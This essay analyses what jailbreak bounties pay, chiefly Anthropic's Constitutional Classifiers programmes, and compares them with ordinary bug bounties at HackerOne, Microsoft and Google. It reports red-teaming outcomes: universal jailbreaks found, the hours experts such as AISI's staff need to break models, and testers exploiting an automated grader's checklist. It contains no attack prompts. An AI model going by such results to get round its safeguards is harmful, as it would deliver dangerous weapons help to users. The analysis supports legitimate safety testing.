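*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the jailbreak bounty that Anthropic announced in August 2024. The company invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of 800 applicants, and asked them to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of those invited, 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the safeguards at least three times.

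Anthropic paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. The 90% confidence interval for the hours runs from 3,242 to 7,417, so hourly pay was probably between $13 and $29. The average active tester worked 26 hours over two months and earned $519. Anthropic usually describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours". That is a cautious figure for showing how well its safeguards held up, but using 3,000 hours to calculate pay gives about $32 an hour, which makes the pay look better than it was.

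The $95,000 includes almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid testers for answering a survey, at $50 a response. Excluding that money, testing paid about $19.50 an hour. One survey response paid about as much as two and a half hours of average testing, and the payment was guaranteed.

Sharma and colleagues used the survey to help estimate the hours. They divided the programme into intervals of equal length and counted a tester as working for the whole of any interval in which that person sent at least one query. The estimate depends heavily on the interval length. A tester who sends one query an hour is counted as working ten minutes of every hour if the intervals last ten minutes, and the full hour if they last an hour. The researchers therefore asked testers partway through how long they had worked, and chose the interval length that made the total from the logs match the total that 69 respondents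 reported.

The estimate therefore depends on the testers' own reports, and Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would mean the real hourly pay was higher. The researchers told respondents that the $50 didn't depend on the hours they gave, which removed one reason to exaggerate, but people who work in short bursts over several weeks can easily misremember their hours. If respondents overstated their time by a quarter, hourly pay was about $25. If they doubled it, pay was about $40. The confidence interval doesn't account for this problem, because the researchers computed it by resampling the survey answers, and resampling can't correct an error that most respondents share. Automated queries matter less, since the estimate moved by less than 150 hours when the researchers left out traffic too fast for a person to have typed.

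Testers sent in 113 reports, of which the researchers counted 85 after removing invalid and superseded ones, or one usable report for every 56 hours of work. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and only nine reports answered more than six questions. Testers earned something only because Anthropic paid for partial success. Under OpenAI's all-or-nothing rule, average pay for the same work would have been close to zero.

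### The public demo and later rounds

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude with these safeguards online for a week and let anyone attack it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four entries, one of them from a team of two, got through all eight questions, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants' time.

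Entrants could not have counted on the full $55,000, however. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It decided afterwards to pay another $25,000 to the two other successful entrants. The promised $30,000 comes to only $8 an hour.

Anthropic announced the prizes on 5 February, two days after the demo opened, so the earliest participants were working for no money. If effort was spread evenly over the week, about 2,640 of the hours came after the announcement, and the promised prizes came to about $11 for each of those hours. But some of the people working then had started before there was a prize and might have continued without one. The demo is better evidence that many people will attack a safeguard for the challenge than of how much work they will do for a given sum.

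The later rounds of Anthropic's bounty offered more money, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the hours for the newest system but not the total payout, so hourly pay can't be calculated. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions, and it took 30 hours to find. No one found a universal jailbreak. Even if Anthropic had paid the full $35,000 for that one attack, it would have added only about $20 per hour of testing. Anthropic presumably paid less, because the attack wasn't universal, though testers may also have earned smaller sums for weaker attacks.

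Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks against an earlier system. The only one against its successor took 100 hours. The top reward before Anthropic raised it, $25,000 per jailbreak, would work out to about $930 an hour for the first four and $250 an hour for the last.

These sums look generous because they leave out the hours of people who didn't succeed. Cunningham and colleagues record 695,000 queries against the older version. At the pace of the newest round, about 114 queries an hour, those would have taken testers roughly 6,100 hours. Four rewards of $25,000 spread over that time come to about $16 an hour. This estimate is crude, since some testers automate their queries and others type each one, and it leaves out payments for partial success. But it is close to the averages for the 2024 programme and the demo.

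### What similar work pays elsewhere

The median information security analyst in the United States earned $62.11 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. These analysts protect an organisation's networks and check them for vulnerabilities. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $75,090 a year and the highest-paid tenth more than $199,850, or roughly $36 and $96 an hour for someone who works 2,080 hours a year.

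Penetration testers do work closer to bug hunting, since companies hire them to break into their own systems. There is no official wage figure for penetration testers alone. The US careers site My Next Move, in *Data sources for Penetration Testers*, uses figures for a broader group called "Computer Occupations, All Other". O*NET's *National Wages* puts the 2025 median for that group at $56.05 an hour. The group includes many other jobs, so this is only a rough guide to penetration testers' pay.

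Official statistics have no category for contract red-teamers, whom AI companies hire to attack models before release. The nearest published figure is for salaried staff at AISI, a British government institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, first published in The New York Times) reports that employees below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. That is about $94 an hour at the top of the scale. The best people may be able to earn more elsewhere, since many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

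| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2025 demo, promised prizes only | $8 |
| Anthropic's February 2025 demo, all prizes | $15 |
| Anthropic's 2024 programme | $20 (range $13 to $29) |
| US computer occupations including penetration testers, median | $56 |
| US information security analysts, median | $62 |
| AISI staff, top of the scale below senior leaders | $94 |

At the median analyst's wage, the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's 2024 programme would have cost about $293,000, three times what the company paid. Exaggerated hours are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since testers would have had to report three times the hours they worked. The comparison slightly understates the gap, because employees usually also get paid leave and other benefits.

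In other ways, the comparison makes the bounty look worse than it is. Employers interview analysts and hire those they think can do the job, while Anthropic's testers included people who described themselves as new to jailbreaking. A US wage is also the wrong comparison for many testers. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 people who looked for flaws in ordinary software, of whom 64 lived in South Asia and 22 in North America. An average of $20 an hour may be attractive in a country where security jobs pay much less, if the tester can live with rare lump-sum payments.

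Hourly pay for ordinary security bounties is harder to judge because no AI company has published how long testers spend on them. OpenAI's average security reward in early 2026 was about $591, which the median analyst earns in nine and a half hours. A tester who earns a reward from half of their searches would have to average under five hours per search, including writing the reports, to match the analyst's hourly pay. That may be realistic for someone who knows the product and is looking for minor flaws.

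The survey of ordinary software bounties offers only a rough check. Of the 115 people who gave Akgul and colleagues their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than about $30,000. But more than half of all respondents worked under ten hours a week, and $30,000 for ten hours a week over 50 weeks would be $60 an hour. The researchers published incomes and hours as separate totals, so readers can't tell how many of the low earners worked very little.

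### How quickly experts succeed

Some people can find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, and testers at the UK AI Security Institute have found one in every system they have examined. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

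The time needed to break a model varies just as much among models of the same age. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said that one company's latest model took about 30 minutes to break and another's took about five hours. On a single model, the team needed about five hours for biological questions and 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The Star reports that in 2026 it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much each company has invested in defending a particular topic, since more capable models have not been much harder to break.

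A tester who found a jailbreak in seven hours and received Anthropic's current maximum of $35,000 would earn $5,000 an hour, far above any wage in the table.

But a bounty tester with equal talent would probably need longer than AISI's staff. By the end of 2025, the institute's red team had spent two years testing models in partnership with most of the leading developers, and it had kept what it learned from each attack. It also has its own software, which can send a model thousands of automated prompts. The seven hours don't include the time it took to build all this. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

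AISI and the bounties also count success differently. To compare the two models, AISI measured how often each complied with forbidden requests. It cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Anthropic's bounty requires a minimum level of detail as well as compliance. The 10-minute attack would probably have earned nothing there because it was already public and so not novel.

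But testers in Anthropic's 2024 programme had some help that a criminal would not get. Anthropic described the design of its safeguards to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed before letting them try again.

A result from Anthropic's later rounds still suggests a real gap in skill. Cunningham and colleagues tested one system for which no bounty participant found a jailbreak that made it answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bounty, which paid at most $35,000, apparently attracted too few of the people who could have won it, or they didn't work on it for long enough.

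### The break-even chance

A tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere gives up $2,600 by spending 26 hours on a bounty. OpenAI pays at most $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, so the attempt makes financial sense only if the chance of success is above $2,600 ÷ $50,000, or about 5%. For Anthropic's $35,000, the chance has to be above about 7%.

The table gives expected hourly pay for 26 hours' work towards the $50,000 reward at different chances of success.

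| Chance of success | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 339 | $6 |
| 1% | $19 |
| 5.2% | $100 |
| 20% | $385 |
| 50% | $962 |

The first row uses Anthropic's demo, in which one entry out of 339 found a universal jailbreak. The row is only an illustration, because the demo lasted a week, participants averaged 11 hours each, and anyone could join. The experienced people whom OpenAI accepts should have better odds. The odds for the general public may be worse than 1 in 339, because that count probably leaves out everyone who failed the first question. Anthropic's chart of the results gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who passed that question.

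Better testers can expect higher hourly pay because they succeed more often and work faster. A tester who is twice as likely to win as a rival and needs half the hours can expect four times the hourly pay from the same reward. A $50,000 reward can therefore be generous for a few specialists but poor pay for nearly everyone else who tries for it.

The 5% threshold applies only if the tester spends all 26 hours whatever happens, and good testers probably give up sooner when an approach isn't working. A tester who has a 2% chance of winning $50,000 and needs 26 hours to succeed has an expected pay of $38 an hour if they always work the full 26 hours. If they can tell after five hours whether the approach is promising, and drop it when it isn't, the average attempt takes only 5.4 hours and expected pay rises to about $184 an hour, so a 2% chance would be good enough. But it takes experience to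 recognise an unpromising approach that early, so this too favours people who have done the work before.

A larger prize would do little for the typical participant. Anthropic would have had to spend $370,000 to pay everyone in the demo $100 an hour. If it had added that money to the existing prizes, the four successful participants would have shared it and the other 335 would still have earned nothing.

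### Paying for effort or for severity

Testers disagree about whether hours should count toward pay. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 people who hunted for bugs in ordinary software. Nine argued that the reward should depend on the severity of the flaw, and three of them mentioned what an exploit might cost the company. Seven thought pay should be proportional to effort as well as outcome. The interviewers didn't raise every topic with every person, so these numbers can't show which view is more common among testers in general.

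Seven interviewees said a programme's table of rewards was a poor guide to what they would earn there, because their income depended more on how many flaws they could find and on possible bonuses. One preferred a programme with modest rewards because they knew it well enough to submit more reports. Three looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws, mostly because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. In a separate survey, testers ranked scope above rewards when choosing a programme, and most interviewees liked a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. These testers are estimating every term in the hourly pay formula, of which companies advertise only the reward.

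The main argument for paying by result is that the company benefits from the flaw, however long it took to find. At $100 an hour, AISI's 10-minute jailbreak would have cost $17 and its seven-hour one $700, while a tester who took 200 hours to find the same flaw would have earned $20,000. The company also can't check how many hours testers work. Sharma and colleagues had to estimate them even though every query went through Anthropic's own systems. Under hourly pay, testers would have a reason to exaggerate their hours, and people with little chance of finding anything would have a reason to sign up.

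Testers may also accept low average pay because they value other benefits of the work, such as learning and enjoyment. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 survey respondents to rate the benefits of bug hunting and used the ratings to estimate a weight for each. Money had the highest weight (0.191), followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140). The chance that a tester rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so the chance of rating money above learning is 0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.170), or only 53%.

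Reputation ranked surprisingly low, above only non-monetary rewards such as free merchandise. Jailbreak bounties have confidentiality agreements that stop testers from publishing their work, but this may hurt testers less than expected if most of them care little about reputation. However, the secrecy also limits what testers can learn from one another, and 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned reading other people's published reports as a way to learn.

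Eight interviewees said something other than money mattered more to them. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, because flaws were easier to find there. These answers support the idea that $20 an hour can be a fair deal for someone who is also learning a trade or having fun. They are weaker evidence that it is fair to specialists who already know the trade and could sell their time elsewhere. The researchers could also reach only people active in bug bounties, which leaves out anyone who had quit over low pay. They gathered their first answers in 2019, years before companies paid for jailbreaks.

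Paying by result also has a weakness, because testers aim at whatever the company measures. In Anthropic's 2024 programme, an automated grader compared each answer with a checklist of details. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly exploited the checklist, with answers that scored well but would have been much less useful to someone building a weapon than an unguarded model's. Until Anthropic introduced its bonus for detailed answers, testers also had no reason to seek more than half the detail an unguarded model would give, since half was enough to earn the reward.

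A stronger objection applies to jailbreak bounties, where the company also gains from searches that fail. A tester who spends 26 hours on a website and finds nothing gives its owner no report and usually no record of the attempt. Anthropic, by contrast, logged every query and cited the thousands of hours of failed attempts as its main evidence that the new safeguards worked. The subtitle of Sharma and colleagues' paper mentions those hours. A skilled tester who tried hard and failed was as useful for this evidence as one who succeeded, and perhaps more welcome, but earned nothing for the testing itself under the bounty's rules.

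Anthropic acknowledged part of this after the demo, when it paid the extra $25,000 to two entrants who had missed the advertised prizes, citing the effort needed to jailbreak the system. But both had passed all eight levels, and the 335 participants who had not were paid nothing for their share of the 3,700 hours.

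## The gap between top earners and everyone else

The four winning entries in Anthropic's demo shared the whole $55,000, and the other 335 participants got nothing. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if one person in a large group earns everything. To calculate it, they take the average difference in earnings between two people picked at random and divide it by twice the average earnings. If *k* people out of *n* split the money equally and the rest earn nothing, this simplifies to:

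Gini = 1 − k/n

For the demo, that gives 1 − 4/339, or about 0.99. The prizes were not equal, but correcting for this hardly changes the result.

Earnings from a single contest can be more unequal than earnings over a year, because people who lose one week may win the next. The size of the difference depends on how often the same people win. If the same 339 people entered a new contest every week for a year, and luck alone picked four winners of equal prizes each time, about 54% would still win nothing, but the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.99 for one contest to about 0.63 for the year. If the same four people won every week, it would stay at 0.99.

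The gap also depends on whether the company pays for partial success. In Anthropic's 2024 programme, 183 active testers produced 85 usable reports, so at least 98 of them earned no more than the fee for answering the survey. The Gini coefficient of pay for testing was therefore at least 0.53, and higher if the successful testers shared the money unevenly. It was probably well below the demo's 0.99, because Anthropic paid for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions.

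### Yearly earnings on HackerOne

No AI company has published how much each of its testers earns in a year, so the best figures come from ordinary software bounties. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025, when testers on the platform earned $81 million. The top 100 received $31.8 million of this, or 39%, and the top ten received $7.6 million. The highest earner made $1,079,738, while the mean was $39,500 and the median $13,800.

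The report calls the top 100 "all-time earners" in one passage, but the sums must be for one year because, according to HackerOne's *The Journey in Data*, eight testers had each passed $1 million in lifetime earnings by 2020.

A median so far below the mean shows that most of the money went to a minority. Half of the testers earned $13,800 or less, so together they received at most about 18% of the total. If the mean covers all $81 million, HackerOne counted about 2,050 people, and the Gini coefficient among them was at least 0.48.

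HackerOne doesn't explain whom it counted, and it probably left out many small earners. The average bounty was $1,090, so a tester with median earnings would have collected about a dozen bounties in the year, which seems too many if the group includes everyone who earned even one. The median for everyone who earned something would probably be much lower.

These figures leave out people who earned nothing. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) reported over one million registered testers. Even if 20,000 people earned something in a year, ten times the number implied by the mean, 98% of the accounts would have earned nothing. Many accounts are surely dormant, though, so that percentage is a poor guide to the odds for someone who actively looks for flaws.

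These figures also come from HackerOne itself. Akgul and colleagues write that such reports appear to be marketing and that nobody has independently verified them. HackerOne needs new testers to keep signing up, which gives it a reason to publicise high earnings and say little about failure.

Academic researchers have studied some older platform data. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reviews *Fixing a Hole*, a study by Ryan Ellis and four colleagues that examined 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7% of participants who sold ten or more bugs received 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. They probably received more than 39% of the money, because they also reported the most valuable bugs.

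The top 1% did not earn much by the standards of the profession. The six people in that group on HackerOne averaged $16,544 a year, and the seven on Facebook averaged $34,255, which Trail of Bits compares to the pay of a pest control worker in Mississippi. These figures understate the testers' total bounty income because the researchers saw only some programmes and could not match Facebook's participants to HackerOne accounts. Both sources have a conflict of interest, since Facebook funded the study and Trail of Bits sells the security audits that its review recommends over bounties.

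### Microsoft's record year

Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 testers in the year to mid-2026, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That total covers all of the company's products, so we can't tell from it how much AI testing pays. The year before, Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 testers (Microsoft, 2025). Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports payments of over $17 million to more than 700 testers.

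| Company and period | Total paid | Testers paid | Mean per paid tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to mid-2025 | $17 million | 344 | $49,400 |
| Microsoft, year to mid-2026 | $20 million | 562 | $35,600 |
| Google, 2025 | $17 million | 700 | $24,000 |

Microsoft's mean payment per tester fell by 28% in a year when its total reached a record, but individual testers did not necessarily earn less. If the 344 testers paid the year before had earned the same again and 218 others had shared the additional $3 million, the newcomers would have averaged just under $14,000 each, which is low enough to explain the fall in the mean.

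The mean is also a poor guide to what a typical tester earned. If one in ten of the 562 testers had earned 80% of the money, those 56 people would have averaged about $286,000 and the other 506 about $7,900. The mean would still be $35,600, the same as if everyone had earned an equal amount. Microsoft pays up to $250,000 for some individual flaws, so one report can earn about seven times the mean. If the median was as far below the mean as on HackerOne, the typical paid tester at Microsoft would have earned about $12,400.

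The mean leaves out everyone who earned nothing. Microsoft (2025) said it worked with "thousands of researchers" in the year it paid 344 people. If that means at least 2,000, no more than 17% of them earned a bounty, and the average across all of them was at most $8,500. Some of the unpaid researchers had found real flaws. Microsoft's *We value your research* describes a "Special Mentions" page that thanks people for valid security or AI safety reports whether or not they earned a reward.

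### What produces the gap

Part of the gap comes from differences in hours worked. In HackerOne's 2025 survey of more than 1,820 testers, 22% spent at least 40 hours a week looking for flaws and 35% spent fewer than ten. At the same hourly pay, someone who works 45 hours a week earns nine times as much as someone who works five. But HackerOne's highest earner made 78 times the median, so hours can't explain the whole gap.

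Many low earners were never trying to make a living from bounties. Wang and colleagues distinguish professional testers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from "incidental" ones, who report flaws they come across while using a product or look for flaws as a hobby. They think incidental testers make up the majority. Google's main programme received reports of 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people in 2023 and 2024, or about two per person.

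Among people who do try, skill matters most, and it matters more because only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Suppose one tester needs ten hours to find a certain flaw and another needs eleven. If both start on the day a company releases a new product, the first earns the whole reward and the second earns nothing. Luck often decides who reports first, but a tester who is slightly faster at everything will win most of the time over a year. Trail of Bits suspects that some top earners specialise in a few kinds of critical bug and set up scanners and alerts so they can start as soon as a suitable programme opens.

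Early success brings invitations to private programmes, where testers have fewer rivals and lose fewer rewards to duplicates. Each new find improves the record that leads to the next invitation. *Fixing a Hole* recommended invite-only programmes partly to reduce the time engineers spend on ineligible reports. According to Trail of Bits, only 4–5% of the bugs reported to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub were eligible for payment, so engineers read 20 to 25 reports for every one that earned money.

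Anthropic's 2024 programme was more open than this. It asked applicants about their experience and set them open-ended questions. Sharma and colleagues then had Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. The method may favour people who describe their work well over people who do it well, but applicants didn't need a history of paid reports, and some newcomers got in.

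Loyalty bonuses widen the gap slightly. *Fixing a Hole* recommended paying testers more with each valid report to keep the best ones from drifting to other programmes, and OpenAI now has a scheme of this type. Its top tier adds only 15% to a reward, while yearly earnings differ 78-fold. An invitation to a private programme is probably worth far more than the bonus.

Testers also pay for their own tools. Two-thirds of those in HackerOne's survey use AI or automation, and 39% named limited access to training or resources as an obstacle to using AI. If a tester spends $200 a month on AI subscriptions and model access, that is 17% of the median income on HackerOne but 0.2% of the top earner's. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty removes some of this cost by giving participants free access to the model they are attacking.

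### Teams and firms

Some top earners are teams. In Anthropic's demo, Sharma and colleagues credit the only universal jailbreak to a team of two. If the pair split their $20,000 prize equally, each got $10,000, the same as the person who won the smaller advertised prize alone. HackerOne's leaderboard now lists groups, which it calls collectives, alongside individuals, and Trail of Bits suspects that teams share some of the highest-earning accounts. Counting each account as one person therefore exaggerates the earnings gap between individuals.

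Sharing rewards also makes income steadier. Suppose five equally good testers each have a 10% chance of winning $50,000 in a year. Working alone, each has a 90% chance of earning nothing. If they split their winnings, the chance of a year without income falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%, while each person's expected income stays at $5,000. They may also find more bugs by dividing up the search and exchanging ideas.

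A security firm can pay its testers a salary from consulting work. A firm like Hacktron AI, whose testers got into OpenAI employees' accounts, can treat months without a reward as a marketing expense, because one impressive find may bring in clients. An individual competing with such a firm has to cover those months from savings or another job. Firms lose much of this advantage in AI bounties with confidentiality agreements, which limit what they can publicize.

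### The same reward in different countries

Companies generally set rewards in dollars and pay the same amount wherever the tester lives. This is fair in one sense, since a report from Lahore is as useful to the company as an identical one from London. But the reward is worth far more to a tester in a country with low wages and prices.

What testers could earn elsewhere also affects who finds it worthwhile to take part. The break-even chance of about 5% for OpenAI's $50,000 biology bounty assumed a tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. For someone who could earn only $10 an hour, the same 26 hours cost $260 in lost wages, and a chance of about 0.5% is enough to break even. People in low-wage countries can therefore sensibly attempt much harder targets or accept much smaller rewards. Trail of Bits argues that, for the same reason, bounties mainly attract people in poorer countries,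 along with students who want to learn the trade.

HackerOne's membership is consistent with this. In 2025, 22% of its community lived in India and 15% in the United States, but the two countries' shares of the earnings may be quite different. Older HackerOne figures in Security Magazine show American testers earning $7.2 million in total, Chinese testers $5.4 million and Indian testers $4.4 million. The membership and earnings figures are from different years, but if India already had more testers than the United States when the older figures were collected, the average Indian tester earned considerably less than the average American.

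Platforms advertise how much top testers earn compared with local wages. A HackerOne press release from 2019 said a top earner could make 40.6 times the median wage in Argentina and 6.3 times the median wage in Sweden. A year earlier, according to Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, HackerOne had said that top earners made 2.7 times the median salary of a software engineer in their own country, and around 16 times in India. Because these comparisons cover only the most successful testers, they do not show what an ordinary tester in Argentina or India could expect to earn.

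Testers in poor countries often pay the same dollar prices for AI subscriptions and computing power as testers elsewhere, so $200 a month could be more than a week's pay. A long search without a reward is also riskier for someone without savings. Because low-wage testers will pursue rewards that others ignore, they compete more with one another for the easier flaws, so each can expect to earn less.

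### Reward for skill or unpaid labour

The gap may exist because bounties pay well for a rare skill and little to people who don't have it. Evidence that the same people keep winning supports this. In *Fixing a Hole*, the top 1% reported bugs to nearly five different programmes on average, which would be hard to do by luck. The top 100 on HackerOne averaged $318,000 in 2025, well above the $199,850 threshold for the best-paid tenth of American security analysts. Even if top testers were underpaid for their skill in the older data, they no longer seem to be, though some of those 100 accounts may belong to teams.

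Pay looks less generous below the top earners. The median respondent in HackerOne's survey spent between 10 and 19 hours a week looking for flaws. If that person also had the median income of $13,800 and worked 50 weeks a year, they earned roughly $15 to $28 an hour, close to the $20 an hour in Anthropic's 2024 programme. This is only a rough estimate, because the survey and the earnings data may cover different groups, and it leaves out testers who earned nothing.

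Another reading of the gap is that companies get a lot of unpaid searching from testers. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, draws on interviews with testers and describes them as gig workers who bear the risks of the job, with companies relying on "vulnerable workers to fix their vulnerable systems". Ellis also co-wrote *Fixing a Hole*, which advised companies to design their bounties around the best testers. The two positions are compatible, since a programme can suit the company and its top earners while most participants do badly.

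Whether the unpaid work is a subsidy depends on what the company gains from it. Suppose 100 testers each search a product for ten hours, and one finds a flaw that earns $5,000. The company has paid $5 an hour for 1,000 hours of searching, which would have cost about $62,000 at the median American analyst's wage. But if one expert could have found the same flaw in 20 hours, the company could have bought the result for about $1,240, and most of the other hours benefited nobody. Unpaid searching helps the company only if it makes someone more likely to find a flaw, or to find it before a criminal does. The company has to weigh this gain against the cost of reading all the reports that earn nothing.

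For ordinary software, much of testers' unpaid work is probably wasted rather than a subsidy to the company. The argument that testers are subsidizing the company is stronger for jailbreak bounties, because failed attacks are useful to it even when many testers have tried the same thing.

Defenders of bounties can reply that testers choose to take part, and that many enjoy the work or learn from it. This is a good answer if testers know the odds. A newcomer can easily find the maximum reward and what the highest earners make, but not how many people looked for flaws last year and earned nothing. Companies can't count everyone who looks for flaws in an ordinary website, but Anthropic and OpenAI know whom they admitted to their private jailbreak bounties and could publish how many of them earned nothing.

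## Whether higher rewards bring better findings

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, after rewards had barely changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues used the increase to study how testers respond to higher pay. They work for Google, their data are private, and the bugs were ordinary software flaws. But nobody has published comparable figures for jailbreaks or prompt injections, so their study is the best evidence on whether higher rewards bring better findings.

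### Google's 2024 increase

Google raised rewards most for the flaws it most wanted reported. In its most important products, the maximum reward for a mistake in the logic that protects data rose from $13,337 to $50,000 if the mistake exposed sensitive personal information, but stayed at $13,337 if it exposed nothing personal or confidential. Rewards for low-priority products hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues had data on 957 bugs, covering 18 months at the old rewards and six at the new ones. They left out bugs from grants and special events, which Google often aims at top testers. They also stopped at the end of 2024, because AI tools then began to change how people look for bugs, and other companies, including OpenAI, raised their own rewards.

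Two other Google bounties served as a comparison, one for abuse of its products and one for its open-source software. Their rewards had stayed about the same since 2022, and 199 testers reported 367 bugs over the two years. If bug hunting had become more popular in general in late 2024, reports to these programmes should have risen too.

The simplest test compares the average number of bugs reported per month before and after the increase in rewards. With this test, an existing trend can look like an effect of the money. If reports had been growing steadily since 2023, the later months would have had more of them even at the old rewards.

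A regression discontinuity deals with this by fitting one straight line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between the two lines in July. A steady trend produces no gap, so a gap suggests that something changed that month. The method assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, and it works badly if testers respond slowly, because someone who starts looking for harder bugs in July may not find one until October. The researchers therefore also tested whether the line became steeper after July.

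### More of the best findings

The total number of bugs rose by 37%, compared with 11% in the two programmes whose rewards had not changed. The regression discontinuity estimate was a jump of 13 bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 29, so the higher rewards may have had no effect on the total. The rise disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate bounty with its own publicity in October 2024.

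The evidence is stronger for the most valuable findings. Bugs in the top tier of products, where a flaw could have global impact, became more common. So did reports that Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good, which the researchers call high-merit. Both increases hold whether or not the cloud bugs are counted.

To compare the size of these responses, the researchers calculated the elasticity of supply:

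elasticity = percentage change in findings ÷ percentage change in average reward

For all bugs, findings rose by 37% and the average reward by 177%, so the elasticity was 0.21. An elasticity above 1 means that findings grew by a larger percentage than the average reward.

| Google's main bounty | Findings per month | Average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
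| Top-tier bugs | 0.33 to 3.33 | $7,417 to $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High-merit reports | 1.50 to 4.67 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The top-tier elasticity of 7.24 is good evidence that testers responded to higher rewards, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they responded. The monthly rates imply only about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. If testers had reported nine bugs in the earlier period, at the same average reward, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. The formula also exaggerates increases that start close to zero. Economists often measure the changes in rewards and reports from the midpoint between the old and new values instead, which gives elasticities of about 2.1 for top-tier bugs and 1.2 for high-merit reports.

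Some of the rise may come from changes in labelling. Google redrew its product categories in the July 2024 reward table, so reviewers may have put fewer of the earlier bugs in the top tier, unless they sorted those bugs by the new categories. Reviewers also decide which reports have high merit, and they may have applied that label more generously once Google was paying more for good work.

The number of high-severity bugs responded much less to higher rewards, with an elasticity of 0.24, possibly because testers can choose which product to attack and how carefully to write a report but have less control over how serious a flaw turns out to be. There was also less room for growth, since reviewers had already graded more than a quarter of bugs as high or critical before the reward increase.

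The average reward is an imperfect measure of price because it also rises when testers find better bugs. In the two comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% although Google had not raised the rewards. Some of the 177% rise in the main bounty must also come from the larger share of top-tier bugs, so the true price increase was smaller. The elasticity for all bugs is therefore somewhat higher than 0.21, though probably still well below 1.

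### The cost of an extra finding

Google's monthly spending on high-merit reports rose from about $7,600 to $60,800. It received 3.17 more reports a month for the additional $53,200, or $16,800 per additional report. That is well above the new average reward of $13,017, because Google also paid the higher rewards for the 1.5 reports a month that it would probably have received anyway. A company can't avoid this cost because it can't tell which reports the increase produced.

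The same sum can be written as a formula:

cost per extra finding = new average reward + old average reward ÷ elasticity

Each extra high-merit report would cost $13,017 + $5,064 ÷ 1.34, or about $16,800. Because the elasticity is uncertain, the cost could range from about $27,000 at the bottom of the elasticity's confidence interval to about $14,000 at the top.

The less bug reports increase in response to higher rewards, the more of the added money goes to bugs that would have been reported anyway. Across all bugs, Google's spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month, and each extra bug cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average reward. Each extra top-tier bug cost about $17,600, only $1,000 more than the average top-tier reward, because Google had received so few of them before. This is a good reason to raise the maximum reward and leave rewards for minor flaws unchanged,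 as Google mostly did.

For $16,800, Google could instead have paid the median American security analyst for about 270 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. Whether the bounty was the better purchase depends on how many such flaws an analyst would find in that time. Wang and colleagues do not establish whether Google's own engineers and tools would have found the same bugs.

### Who responded

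The researchers separated newcomers from veterans, who had reported to the programme before. Because some veterans always drop out and some newcomers always arrive, the researchers compared the six months after the increase with earlier six-month periods.

Veterans found most of the additional high-value bugs, but their total output did not rise. They seem to have moved from easier targets to harder ones. The middle tier of products' share of bugs fell by about half, while the bottom tier's did not fall.

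Newcomers found a larger share of all bugs than in earlier periods, although the number of newcomers was no higher than usual. A few were very productive, but most never found a bug that Google passed to a product team.

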